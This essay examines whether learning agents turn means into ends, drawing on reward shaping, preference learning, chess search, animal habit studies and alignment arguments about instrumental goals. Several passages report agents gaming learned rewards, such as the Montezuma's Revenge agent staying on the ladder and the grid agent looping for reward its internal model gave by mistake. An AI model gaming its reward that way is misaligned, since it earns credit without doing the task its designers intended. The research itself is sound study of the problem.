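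Shaping would also make the three-state example safe. Without discounting, the agent would get an extra reward of 18.6 for reaching the instrumental goal, 1.2 for moving on to the terminal goal and −19.8 for returning to the common state. These extra rewards add up to zero on every round, and staying at the instrumental goal adds none, so the long-run averages would still be 0.19 for moving on and −1 for staying.

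Rewarding an agent for progress goes wrong when it can lose that progress without losing the reward it gained. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent was rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without arriving. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward from circling. Ng and colleagues prove that any added reward that doesn't cancel in this way may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

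Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why shaping is safe. An agent that uses the potential to set its initial action values makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without those values and receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct. Experience can't correct a reward for value itself in this way, because the agent actually receives that reward every time.

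The same distinction matters in preference learning. When the potential is the true value function, the task's reward and the shaping reward add up to the TD error, *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). Its average for an action is that action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones. The standard method then learns the advantage, and maximizing it preserves the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents in that work performed poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned advantage was only approximate.

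Whether preference learning turns means into ends therefore depends partly on whether people prefer clips that end in a good position or clips in which the agent acts well. In the corridor, for example, a clip of an agent standing still at the open door ends in the best position, but the agent is making a mistake by standing still.

### The agent on the ladder

Agents have exploited learned rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games using expert demonstrations and rewards learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. They normally kept collecting comparisons during training, but in a separate test they trained a new agent on a reward model from a successful run without updating the model. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the predicted reward rose while the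 actual score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video from the experiment in which the agent stays at the top of the ladder and never goes on to the key. The learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests that the model was rewarding progress toward the key. The agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely, so the ladder resembles the instrumental goal in the three-state example.

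The result with frozen reward models is weaker evidence that human judgment causes the problem, because those models appear to have learned from simulated comparisons based on the game's own score. Such comparisons don't account for what happens after a clip. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the models matched the true reward less precisely over short periods, so agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time.

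Their experiments with human judges provide more direct evidence. The judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where agents repeated useless behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because it could get an easy hit when play restarted.

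Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was no longer being updated. When feedback continued, people could mark down a useless behavior once the agent started doing it often. This worked in Atari games, where a short clip can reveal that an agent is stuck. It would be harder in a task where the people giving feedback mistake the means for progress.

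### Rewards that outlast the teacher

A learned reward can also keep a behavior going after its original source has gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, use this to model how children continue to act on what their caregivers taught them. Their agent moves around a small grid with obstacles and pays a small cost for each step forward. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. Meanwhile, a separate network, the internal social reward model, learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. The agent's total reward is

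$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

*R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward, and *R*ᵢ is the internal model's prediction. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward as soon as the caregiver leaves.

The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, just as the corridor agent gradually stops valuing the key when the prize is gone. The agent with the internal model kept going to the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

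The internal reward also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training with one obstacle, the agent learned to deal with five using only its internal reward. It did significantly better than an agent that had stopped learning and not significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's rewards.

The quality of the internal model mattered a great deal. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

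In another experiment, the agent had to move a boulder so that a second agent could reach a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second one got there. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might more naturally praise the agent as soon as the boulder moves. The agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, unless it could work out why the caregiver approved. They did not test this version, but a learner could come to treat a teacher's means as its own end in this way.

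### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn the reward and the person's estimates of value together, then train the agent only on the reward. Reward and value affect a clip's score differently, so the method can separate them. A state's reward counts whenever the clip passes through it, while its value counts only if the clip ends there. If people like clips that end with the key but don't care whether the key appears earlier in a clip that ends elsewhere, the key has value to them but no reward.

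The method doesn't require people's beliefs to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares and stay there. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so this person gave high values to all four corners. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

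Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons. Larger differences in value slowed learning, because they hid the smaller effect of reward on people's choices. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state, since the final values then canceled out.

These simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed. The method would also work for people who considered only the reward inside a clip, since their estimates of value would be zero. But if people judged by advantage and had false beliefs about the environment, the learned reward could be wrong.

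The remaining error could also matter. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the agent in the three-state example would stay at the instrumental goal if the learned reward there were too high by about 0.06. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the simulated grid is a different environment and its figure is an average over all squares. Still, a reward that is accurate enough for one task may be too inaccurate for another in which the agent can stay at an instrumental goal indefinitely.

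## Is a stored value a terminal value or only inertia?

An agent trained on a faulty learned reward may stay at an instrumental goal forever, whereas the corridor agent gives up on the key after enough trips to an empty room. Both keep pursuing a means that no longer leads anywhere. It seems natural to say that the agent with the faulty reward has a new end, while the corridor agent shows only inertia, meaning that its old behavior continues until something corrects it. Four tests make the difference more precise:

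- The news test: does the agent stop pursuing the state when it learns that the end is gone?
- The fading test: does the pursuit weaken as the agent keeps finding that the state leads to nothing?
- The detour test: does the agent find new routes to the state when something blocks the usual one?
- The price test: does the agent give up other goods to reach or keep the state?

Yudkowsky's shopper, who needed car keys to buy chocolate, dropped the keys on hearing the chocolate was gone. Before the news, the shopper would have hunted for a spare set and might have paid a locksmith. People find detours and make sacrifices for means as well as for ends, so these two tests only show that an agent has a goal. The news and fading tests show whether the goal still depends on something else. A state looks most like an end when the agent finds detours and makes sacrifices to reach it, and neither news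 nor experience stops the pursuit. If the agent persists but doesn't find detours, its behavior looks more like inertia.

An agent that keeps acting the same way after learning that a reward has lost value may also have misunderstood the change, or the change may have been too small. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts an action that used to earn that reward. Reducing the reward's value slightly, such as by letting subjects eat their fill of one food, did not affect this tendency, but making the reward completely unattractive substantially disrupted it.

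### Five agents in the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent has stored values of 8.1 for the entrance, 9 for holding the key and 10 for standing at the open door. Someone then removes the prize and tells the agent that it is gone. The agent's response depends on how it uses these stored values.

An agent with a fixed habit walks forward whenever it is at the entrance. The news makes no difference, because the habit doesn't refer to the prize. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he walks to an open door instead, but he needs a goal to find that detour. An agent with only the habit would also walk past a coin of any size, so it loses other goods without comparing them with the key.

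An agent that uses stored values greedily moves to whichever adjacent state has the highest value. Its table changes with experience but not with the news. It can make trades, passing up a coin worth 4 to get the key but taking a coin worth 9 over the key. It handles detours poorly. If a barrier blocks the corridor and the way around starts in a room with a low stored value, the agent hovers near the barrier until learning has lowered the values on its side of the barrier.

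A planner with a limited search adds up the rewards on the next few steps, then adds the stored value of the last state it reaches. From the entrance, a planner that looks two steps ahead reaches the open door in its search and calculates 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so it sets off. Once it has the key, its two-step search reaches the empty room, and it gives up. A planner that looks three steps ahead never leaves the entrance. People may plan in a similar way. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested this with a three-step version of the spaceship task in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016). According to Kool and colleagues, participants seemed to plan as far as the second step and use stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for both the second and third steps.

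The subpolicy keeps fetching the key for its pseudo-reward. It may take a longer walk to reach the key, but only the chooser can compare the key with a coin outside the subtask.

An agent whose only reward includes the value of the key can know that the room is empty and still head for the key. It may also sacrifice a lot for the key, like the agent in the three-state example that gave up the terminal goal to stay at the instrumental one.

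The table is an original analysis based on how each agent chooses and learns, and its answers are not experimental results.

| Agent | Stops at the news? | Fades with experience? | Finds detours? | Gives up other goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | No | Only as other responses replace it | No | Loses them without comparing |
| Greedy user of stored values | No | Yes, if it keeps learning | Only easy ones | Yes, up to the stored value |
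| Planner with a limited search | Only if the search reaches the missing end | Yes, if it keeps learning | Yes, within its search | Yes, up to the stored value |
| Subpolicy with a pseudo-reward | No, but its chooser can drop it | No | Yes, by planning or relearning | Only within its subtask |
| Agent whose reward contains the value | No | No | Yes, by planning or relearning | Yes |

The agent whose reward contains the value responds the same way as an agent that wants the key for its own sake. It also has no other reward that the key could be a means to, so it is reasonable to call the key its end. The fixed habit and the greedy agent are better examples of inertia.

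These answers depend on the whole agent, not just the stored number. For example, if someone switches off the greedy agent's learning, its pursuit of the key no longer fades.

### Piece values and the limit of a search

Chess makes the planner's case harder to judge. Players commonly count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. These numbers aren't part of the rules, under which a player wins by checkmate. They summarize how much each piece usually helps. A simple chess program scores checkmate above any number of pieces, but it usually can't search to the end of the game, so it searches a few moves ahead and counts the pieces left on the board.

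An old trap called Légal's mate shows how this can fail. In one version, White moves a knight, which lets Black's bishop capture the queen. If Black takes the queen, White's bishop captures a pawn and gives check. Black's king has only one legal move, and White's other knight then gives checkmate. The mate comes on the fourth move, counting each player's moves separately and starting with the capture of the queen.

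If a program playing Black searches three moves ahead, its search ends just before the mate. At that point Black has won a queen and lost two pawns, so the program scores the position as 7 points in Black's favor and takes the queen. If it searched one move deeper, it would find the mate and not take the queen.

The program can also find indirect ways to win a queen. It might sacrifice a bishop to draw the enemy king onto a square where a knight can attack king and queen together. A bishop is worth 3 points and a queen 9, so the program makes the sacrifice even if its own king is in fatal danger just beyond the search limit. If the opponent moves the queen away, the program looks for another way to trap it.

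A chess program may also choose a move that preserves a stored value only within its search. Suppose it is about to lose a rook, but it can first give away a pawn with a check that the opponent has to answer. The loss of the rook then falls outside the search, so the program counts only the lost pawn. A few moves later, it loses the rook as well. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

Flexible search aimed at a stored value looks more like the pursuit of an end than a habit does. To predict a habit, we would need a list of situations and responses, which would be no use in a new situation. But we can predict the chess program's moves, even in positions nobody has seen before, by assuming it is trying to win the queen. The program may also value a square or a fork only as a means to winning the queen, and it drops them as soon as they stop serving that purpose. A mistaken value can therefore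 do more damage in an agent that searches well than in one that acts from habit, because an obstacle that would stop the habit only makes the searcher look for another way.

The chess program's flexibility comes from its search, not from the value of 9 it assigns to a queen. It gives up its queen when the search finds a checkmate that follows, but if it looked only one move ahead, the same piece values would make it capture any undefended piece. Winning a queen is a means when the search covers what follows from it, and works like an end at the point where the search stops.

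A change in the rules separates the two roles. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. If someone gave the program this rule but left the old piece values in place, it would protect its pieces for most of the game as if it were devoted to them. It would start throwing them away, with apparent indifference, once it was within a few moves of losing them all.

Such a value can fairly be called terminal for one decision. It stays terminal over many decisions unless something, such as training on the results of games, revises the piece values.

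### Animals and learned signals

Animals, too, can work for something whose value they have learned. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a light that has previously come on before food. Animals can learn to press a lever that turns on the light even if no food arrives while they are learning. This resembles a detour, because the animals find a new way to reach a state with a stored value. TD learning would explain this without treating the light as a new terminal value, and it predicts that the animals will stop working for the light after it has come on often enough without food.

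Learned value can also make animals act against their own interests. Pigeons peck at a key that lights up before food arrives, even when they don't need to peck to get the food. In one version of the experiment, researchers withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked the lit key. The pigeons pecked less, but they kept pecking and so got less food than they could have.

Dayan and colleagues explain this as a contest between what the bird has learned about its actions and an inborn tendency to approach anything that predicts food. Their model gives the chance that the bird holds back:

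$$P(\text{hold back}) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v]\big)$$

Here *q*_N is the learned value of holding back, which approaches 1, and *q*_G is the learned value of pecking, which approaches 0. The learned value of the lit key, *v*, is the average amount of food per trial. The weight ω sets the strength of the inborn tendency, μ sets how strongly the bird favors the better-rated action, and σ turns the result into a probability.

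With μ = 5, the bird holds back about 99% of the time with no inborn tendency (ω = 0), about 95% with ω = 0.2, and about 40% with ω = 0.8. The bird doesn't end up pecking on every trial because pecking reduces the food, which lowers *v* and weakens the urge to peck.

Animals that had learned to drop an object into a chute for food later struggled to let go of it. This related failure looks even more like a means turning into an end, since an observer might conclude that the animals had come to want the object more than the food.

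But Dayan and colleagues argue that the two systems need not have different goals. Both can value the light because of the food, while one works to switch it on and the other just approaches it. The inborn system has only a few crude responses, so it approaches even when that is the wrong thing to do. For example, dogs released close to food on the other side of a fence ran straight toward the food and failed to reach it, although they obviously still wanted it. When released farther away, they ran around the fence. On this account, the pigeons and the dogs show how rigid a response to learned value can be, but they provide little evidence that the animals acquired new ends.

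The same animal can also respond to a change in its needs at one step of a task but not at the step before. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever and then open a flap to get food. When they were full and no food was coming, they still pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap. Wanting to press the lever for its own sake would explain the pressing, but a stale value explains both the pressing and the failure to open the flap. The rats' fullness affected how they responded to food right in front of them, while the lever's value still came from when they were hungry.

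In a similar experiment, hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave sugar water and pulling a chain gave food pellets. When they were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

### Goals that people select by habit

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people use stored values to choose a goal and then plan how to reach it, which would combine the speed of habit with the flexibility of planning. A journalist, for example, might adopt the goal "obtain interviews" every day because it has worked well before. The journalist would still have to plan each interview, because interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident.

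Their experiments used a modified version of the two-step task. On each trial, participants chose between two actions from a set of four. Some actions usually led to a blue state and the others to a red one, but every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Suppose someone chooses an action that usually leads to blue, lands on green and gets a reward. The reward is no reason to aim for blue, since green was equally likely after any choice. A learner that stores values for actions would favor the same action again, but not a different action that also usually leads to blue.

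Participants did become more likely to choose the different action. The reward had apparently raised the value of blue as a goal, and they then worked out another way to get there. In this account, they resemble the chess program, selecting a goal by its stored value but staying flexible about how to reach it. However, both blue and red could still lead to rewards, so the result doesn't show that people would keep pursuing a goal they knew to be worthless.

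Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*. They had 86 people look at moving colored shapes and told them on each trial whether to judge color, shape or direction of motion. For each person, correct judgments of one feature earned a reward 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the other two. After a six-minute break, the participants continued the task, knowing that they could no longer earn rewards.

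Participants were still more accurate, and about 1.7% faster, under the rule that had earned high rewards. Yet Ballard and colleagues found no evidence that switching away from this rule was slower than switching between the other two. Participants had to follow whichever rule appeared, so the experiment could not show whether they would have chosen the previously rewarded rule or given up anything to follow it.

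### Rival accounts of means and ends

The four tests apply only if there is a stored value to examine. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) argue in *Habits without Values* that habits don't depend on one. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the agent has taken it recently and often, whatever the result. In a simple version, habit strength might move halfway toward 1 with each repetition. A habit with a strength of 0.5 would then rise to 0.75 after one trip to the empty room and to 0.875 after another, while a stored value would fall.

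According to Miller and colleagues, the model explains why habits persist when an outcome loses its appeal or no longer depends on the action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out the competing view that a habit is a stored value for an action in a given context, learned from past rewards.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* supports the value-free view. The researchers varied how often people made a choice separately from how much reward it brought, and choices made more often became stronger habits. This kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. It also had no relation to the habits people reported in daily life, so it is uncertain how far the result applies outside the laboratory. If the value-free view is right, a pure habit can't turn an instrumental value into a terminal one, because it contains no value. That removes one of the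 five agents from the dispute. A pure habit also doesn't explain why Cushman and Morris's participants chose a different action that served the same goal.

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define an intrinsic desire, or wanting something for its own sake, as having a reward-learning system that treats the thing as a reward. By this definition, the agent whose reward includes the value of the key has an intrinsic desire, and so does the subpolicy with its pseudo-reward. TD learning is harder to classify. The agent learns from *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), so arriving at a state with a high stored value can teach it as much as a reward can. If everything that drives learning in this way counts as a reward, the agent has an intrinsic desire for the key as soon as the key's stored value rises.

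A defender of the theory could use only *r* to identify an agent's ends. This distinguishes ends from means in a computer program, where *r* has its own line of code, but it is less clear how to find *r* in a brain whose dopamine neurons respond in much the same way to rewards and to signals that predict them. The theory also seems to imply that an agent loses all its intrinsic desires when its learning is switched off, even if it still traps queens as cleverly as before.

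Another view rejects the distinction itself and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they rarely change, and newer genes have evolved to work with them. Calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the newer ones "instrumental" might even help someone predict how plants evolve. But evolution doesn't preserve chlorophyll for its own sake. A better gene could replace it in principle, except that too many other things now depend on it. In the same way, people begin with a few early values, develop strategies to serve them, and then build further strategies on top of those. On this view, goals differ only in how much power they have over one another and how easily they can be replaced. (Whether agents with limited computation have to create lasting goals in this way is a separate dispute.)

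The news test measures something close to this kind of power. The chocolate has power over the keys if an agent stops pursuing the keys when it loses the chocolate, but still pursues the chocolate when it loses the keys. This asymmetry is most of what people mean by an end and a means, and it exists because the agent's wish for the keys depends on believing that they lead to chocolate.

The analogy doesn't always match how people come to love an activity either. Many people do a job for years without coming to love it, and some love an activity the first time they try it. The analogy is more convincing as a warning that goals come in degrees. A person who has built a career, friendships and a daily routine around a means may find it very hard to give up, even after learning that it no longer serves its original purpose.

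A related proposal replaces the distinction between means and ends with one between managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose someone wants caffeine and starts a mental process for getting coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and they settle for tea, that process should stop instead of pushing them to walk to a café. A managed goal operates within limits, and the process that created it can change or stop it. A goal is unmanaged if no higher process can do this. Most goals would fall somewhere between the two.

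This describes the subpolicy well, since the chooser manages it and a copy of it in a machine without a chooser would be unmanaged. But a chooser that can stop a goal may still fail to stop it at the right time. If it gets no information that the prize is missing, it may go on selecting the key. Stopping a goal also doesn't always require a separate process, since a careful person can drop a pointless errand without one. The proposal fits the chess program even less well, because the program has only a search and a list of piece values, with no separate process for getting queens that a chooser could stop. To keep it from pursuing a worthless queen, someone has to change the list or let the search run further.

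## Does limited computation turn means into ends?

A chess program that could search every game to its end would need no piece values. It pursues queens only because its search has to stop somewhere. All real agents have limited computing power, so perhaps they all come to pursue means in this way. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tracing every consequence of an action to its end takes too much computation.
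2. An agent can save much of that computation by storing the value of a means.
3. Training and competition favor agents that save it.
4. An agent that uses a stored value without the reason for it pursues the means unconditionally.
5. Therefore, agents with limited computation acquire new ends.

Few people dispute that tracing every consequence of an action takes too much computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality to AI agents, which generally can't calculate the best policy over all possible futures, so they have to settle for one that seems adequate. Storing a value also clearly saves computation if the agent uses it often enough to make up for the computation needed to learn it. It is less clear that training favors the agents that use the least computation, or that a stored value has to lose its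 link to the conditions that made it worth having.

### A means with conditions attached

Suppose the corridor agent can either walk to the key in three steps or pull a lever that delivers the key in one step but jams the door. The agent has a stored value of 9 for holding the key. If it applies this value regardless of how it gets the key, walking is worth 0.9³ × 9 = 6.56 and pulling the lever is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It therefore pulls the lever and loses the prize, whereas an agent that values the key only for opening the door would walk.

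According to Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, any competent agent already plans in the second way. Arbital is an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment. The article defends the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal. Critics of the thesis argue that agents will always be better at acquiring resources if they want them for their own sake than if they want them for something else. If so, the most capable agents would all want resources as an end.

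Arbital's answer uses a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. To do this it needs matter, so it explores space, builds probes, gathers materials for the probes, and lays rails for a cart of titanium. It has to do each of these things in such a way that it doesn't harm the goals higher up. The article writes *W*₁′ for all the states in which the AI controls matter, and *W*₁ for the ones among them that are good for making paperclips:

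$$W_1 \subset W_1' \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid W_1] \text{ high}$$

Here *U*₀ is the number of paperclips. In the corridor example, *W*₁′ would be every situation in which the agent holds the key, and *W*₁ would be only those in which the door also still works.

An AI that wanted matter for its own sake would need nearly all the same conditions as one that wanted it for making paperclips, because it also mustn't lay rails in a way that ruins its probes. It could skip only the check that the matter can still become paperclips. Most of the effort goes into designing probes and factories, which both AIs would have to do.

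According to Arbital, the planner can lay rails without thinking much about what the titanium is for, as long as its options are narrow. It would have to look further ahead if it could also build a separate superintelligence whose only goal was to lay rails. Similarly, until someone installs the lever, an agent that can only walk and pick things up loses nothing by storing "get the key" without the reason for getting it.

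Arbital also points out that the best chess programs don't consist of competing parts that each pursue something like protecting the queen, whatever the consequences. But these programs still use stored values. Leela's network predicts the winner from the whole position, so how much a queen adds depends on the other pieces. A simple piece count gives a queen the same value in every position. Chess therefore shows that a stored value can reflect many of the conditions that make something useful, though one that takes little computation may not.

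### What a 5% cost would mean

The Arbital article argues that checking subgoals against the top goal would be worthwhile even if it took 5% more computation. The article assumes the 5% figure for the sake of argument.

Suppose an AI can build one of two helpers to gather resources. With the same computing power, a careful helper gathers about 95 units and hands them over, while a hoarder gathers 100 and keeps them. The AI builds the careful helper because it would get nothing from the hoarder.

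This is convincing for an agent that foresees what its helpers will do, but training only responds to results. Suppose that checking for jammed doors reduces the corridor agent's reward by 0.2 per trip, and that failing to check loses the prize of 10 in every building with a lever. Ignoring discounting, checking increases average reward only if more than 2% of the training buildings have levers. If fewer do, training favors the agent that values the key unconditionally. If nothing in training penalizes computation, that agent has no advantage in buildings without levers, though a small network may still lack the capacity for the check.

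Arbital's reply is also mainly about superintelligence. The difference between controlling matter and controlling usable matter is obvious to a human, so an AI that outperforms humans should notice it too. An agent whose value table doesn't record whether the door works can't notice the equivalent difference between a door and a usable door.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that even capable agents face pressure to value means for their own sake, which is how means "harden into ends". It accepts that an AI could do science and gather computing power solely to make paperclips. But it argues that to survive competition, this AI would have to keep its goal intact as its understanding of the world changed, for example by translating "paperclip" into the terms of each new theory of physics. Rivals that directly valued intelligence and keeping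 their options open would avoid this work.

Even a small advantage could matter if it compounded. An agent that grew 5% more than its rival in every round would be more than 11 times its rival's size after 50 rounds. But nobody has measured how much keeping a goal intact would slow an agent's growth, and the AI could spend nearly all its effort on growth first and make paperclips later. It might also win early and face no more competition, a possibility that the essay calls "the real crux". The essay names results that would count against it, such as self-modifying systems that keep arbitrary goals without drifting toward more general ones. Even if the essay is right, it only gives a reason to expect ends that are useful almost everywhere, such as intelligence, and not ends such as keys.

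### Whether stored goals keep their constraints

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that means come with constraints that ends lack. Someone whose only goal was to bake a chocolate cake wouldn't care if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if they went out to buy cocoa powder for it, they would care if the oven melted while they were away, or if they broke the eggs in their hurry. Getting cocoa is only useful if the rest of the recipe is still possible.

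A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of a restaurant's success faces broader constraints. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that many other dishes might need. The chef also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that an AI whose goals were all of this kind would avoid getting in people's way and be easier to correct.

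The constraints exist because the cocoa is for the cake, so an agent that stores only "get cocoa" loses them. It could instead store "get cocoa without damaging the oven or the eggs" and forget about the cake. That agent would avoid some harm, but if someone canceled the cake, it would still go out for cocoa because it had no record of what the cocoa was for.

A comment on the essay compares two ways for an agent to avoid spoiling its final goal. It can check each plan's effects on that goal, or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes. Checking takes much more computation when an agent pursues many subgoals at once. With ten subgoals and three possible plans for each, there are 59,049 combinations of plans to check, but only 30 separate plans to keep within limits. The limits also work for an agent that has lost track of the final goal.

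However, fixed limits can block useful actions. Another comment gives the example of a restaurant that closes for renovation so that it can seat more customers. The closure stops every chef from cooking but helps the restaurant succeed, and a chef who remembered only the constraint would oppose it.

Prices are a more flexible way to store constraints. One commenter imagines an AI that controls many robots but can't plan all their movements together. It gives an internal price to everything it uses, such as iron ore and robot hours, looks for decisions that make a local profit, and then updates the prices. In the kitchen, suppose the oven has a price of 500. A shortcut that saves 2 but has a 10% chance of ruining the oven has an expected cost of 50, so the agent rejects it without thinking about the cake.

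These prices are cached values, but they don't make the agent pursue cocoa unconditionally, because it weighs cocoa against everything else that has a price. The method fails when prices are out of date or when something has no price. Damage to the AI's reputation, for example, might be too hard to price in a society that reacts in complicated ways.

### When a limited agent benefits from a new end

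Some limited agents serve their designer better when they pursue an end the designer doesn't share. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separated the designer's reward from the reward the agent pursues, then searched for the agent reward that would maximize the designer's.

The agent was a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer wanted only to maximize the number of worms eaten. The bird's own reward could also include a bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place.

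In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When the worm was out of range, all actions looked equally good to the bird, so it moved at random. The bonus made it explore systematically. At some planning depths, this helped at least as much as being able to plan two more steps ahead. The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

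In the second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but saw the worm only when standing on it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Bird with a reward for worms only | 0.0086 |
| Bird that moves at random | 6.0 |
| Bird with the best mixture of rewards | 74.5 |
| Planner that keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The best mixture gave the novelty bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. A designer who cared only about worms would therefore do best to reward the bird mostly for novelty, which makes novelty an end for the bird even though the designer values it only as a means of finding worms.

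This supports the claim that selection by results can favor new ends. The researchers chose the bird's reward after simulating many alternatives, so the bird did not itself turn a means into an end. Evolution, or a training process that compares many agents, might select rewards in a similar way.

*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares new rewards with stored values that a planner adds where its search stops. If the planner's only limitation is how far it can look ahead, correct stored values remove all the resulting error, so no new reward can do better. For example, a corridor agent that looks one step ahead and has the right value for each state chooses as well as one that searches all the way to the prize.

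New rewards can do better than a stored value when the planner has other limitations too. It may sample only some of the possible outcomes, or spend the early part of its search on bad moves. These errors occur throughout the search, but a stored value only changes the score of the final state. A reward can count at every step, so it can also favor one of two routes that end in the same state.

A short planning horizon therefore gives an agent a reason to cache values, but does not by itself give it a reason to acquire a new end. But in practice, an agent with a short horizon rarely has perfectly correct values to cache.

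### Hiring employees

Some people defend the argument by saying that large tasks require goals that are valued partly for their own sake. They compare creating a goal to hiring an employee. A company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and on this view an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense. New goals, like new employees, need not be bad for the existing ones.

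The objection is that a new goal competes with the old ones, so creating it is worthwhile only if the agent can't calculate what to do directly from its original goal. Agents can make this calculation in many small tasks, so someone who thinks it is impossible in large ones needs to explain what changes as a task grows.

One possible explanation is that supervision takes time. If ten employees each make 100 decisions a day, their manager can't review all 1,000, but could review only the 20 that exceed a spending limit. The employees would then make the routine decisions themselves, without having any say in the company's purpose. An agent could supervise its subgoals similarly by checking only the choices that might have serious consequences outside the subgoal.

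Employees also have ends before anyone hires them, such as supporting their families, whereas a subgoal has only the ends its design gives it. The comparison therefore fits a subpolicy with its own pseudo-reward better than a step in a written plan, which the planner can delete.

### Values built from heuristics

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes how a trained agent could acquire ends without anyone choosing them. Training first produces many heuristics, simple rules that recommend actions in particular situations. Each rule survives because it helps earn reward, but it refers only to something more immediate. Rules for playing chess well, for instance, refer only to chess, whatever the reason for playing.

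Later, training gives the agent a general ability to search for plans, which needs a goal. The agent may have no concept of what the training reward measures. Even if it has one, searching for reward directly would bypass everything stored in its heuristics. The agent therefore works out what each heuristic tends to achieve and adopts those results as goals.

The agent combines its goals partly because consulting a long list of heuristics before every decision would be slow. If two goals together usually keep some third thing at a steady level, the agent adopts the third thing as its goal and stops caring about the original two. In Ruthenis's example, a vain man grows up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He later concludes that he values objects that signify high status, and would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

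In this example, saving computation turns ends into means. The man used to want the cars for their own sake, but now they are just one way to show status. The model still supports the argument in another way, because all the agent's goals began as means of earning reward in training.

The change may be reversible, but only if the older goal still exists. For example, a person who loses their faith might realize that religion had given them a sense of community, and look for community elsewhere. Ruthenis suggests that in people, a combined value can take over the rewards that used to sustain the original values, which may then die out. A model that no longer learns, however, would keep its original heuristics.

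The model is theoretical, and it depends on which heuristics count as goals. Ruthenis considers whether a knack for folding blankets is a very weak value or only a skill, and tentatively decides that it is a value. If such knacks are only skills, an agent could have many heuristics but gain few ends from them.

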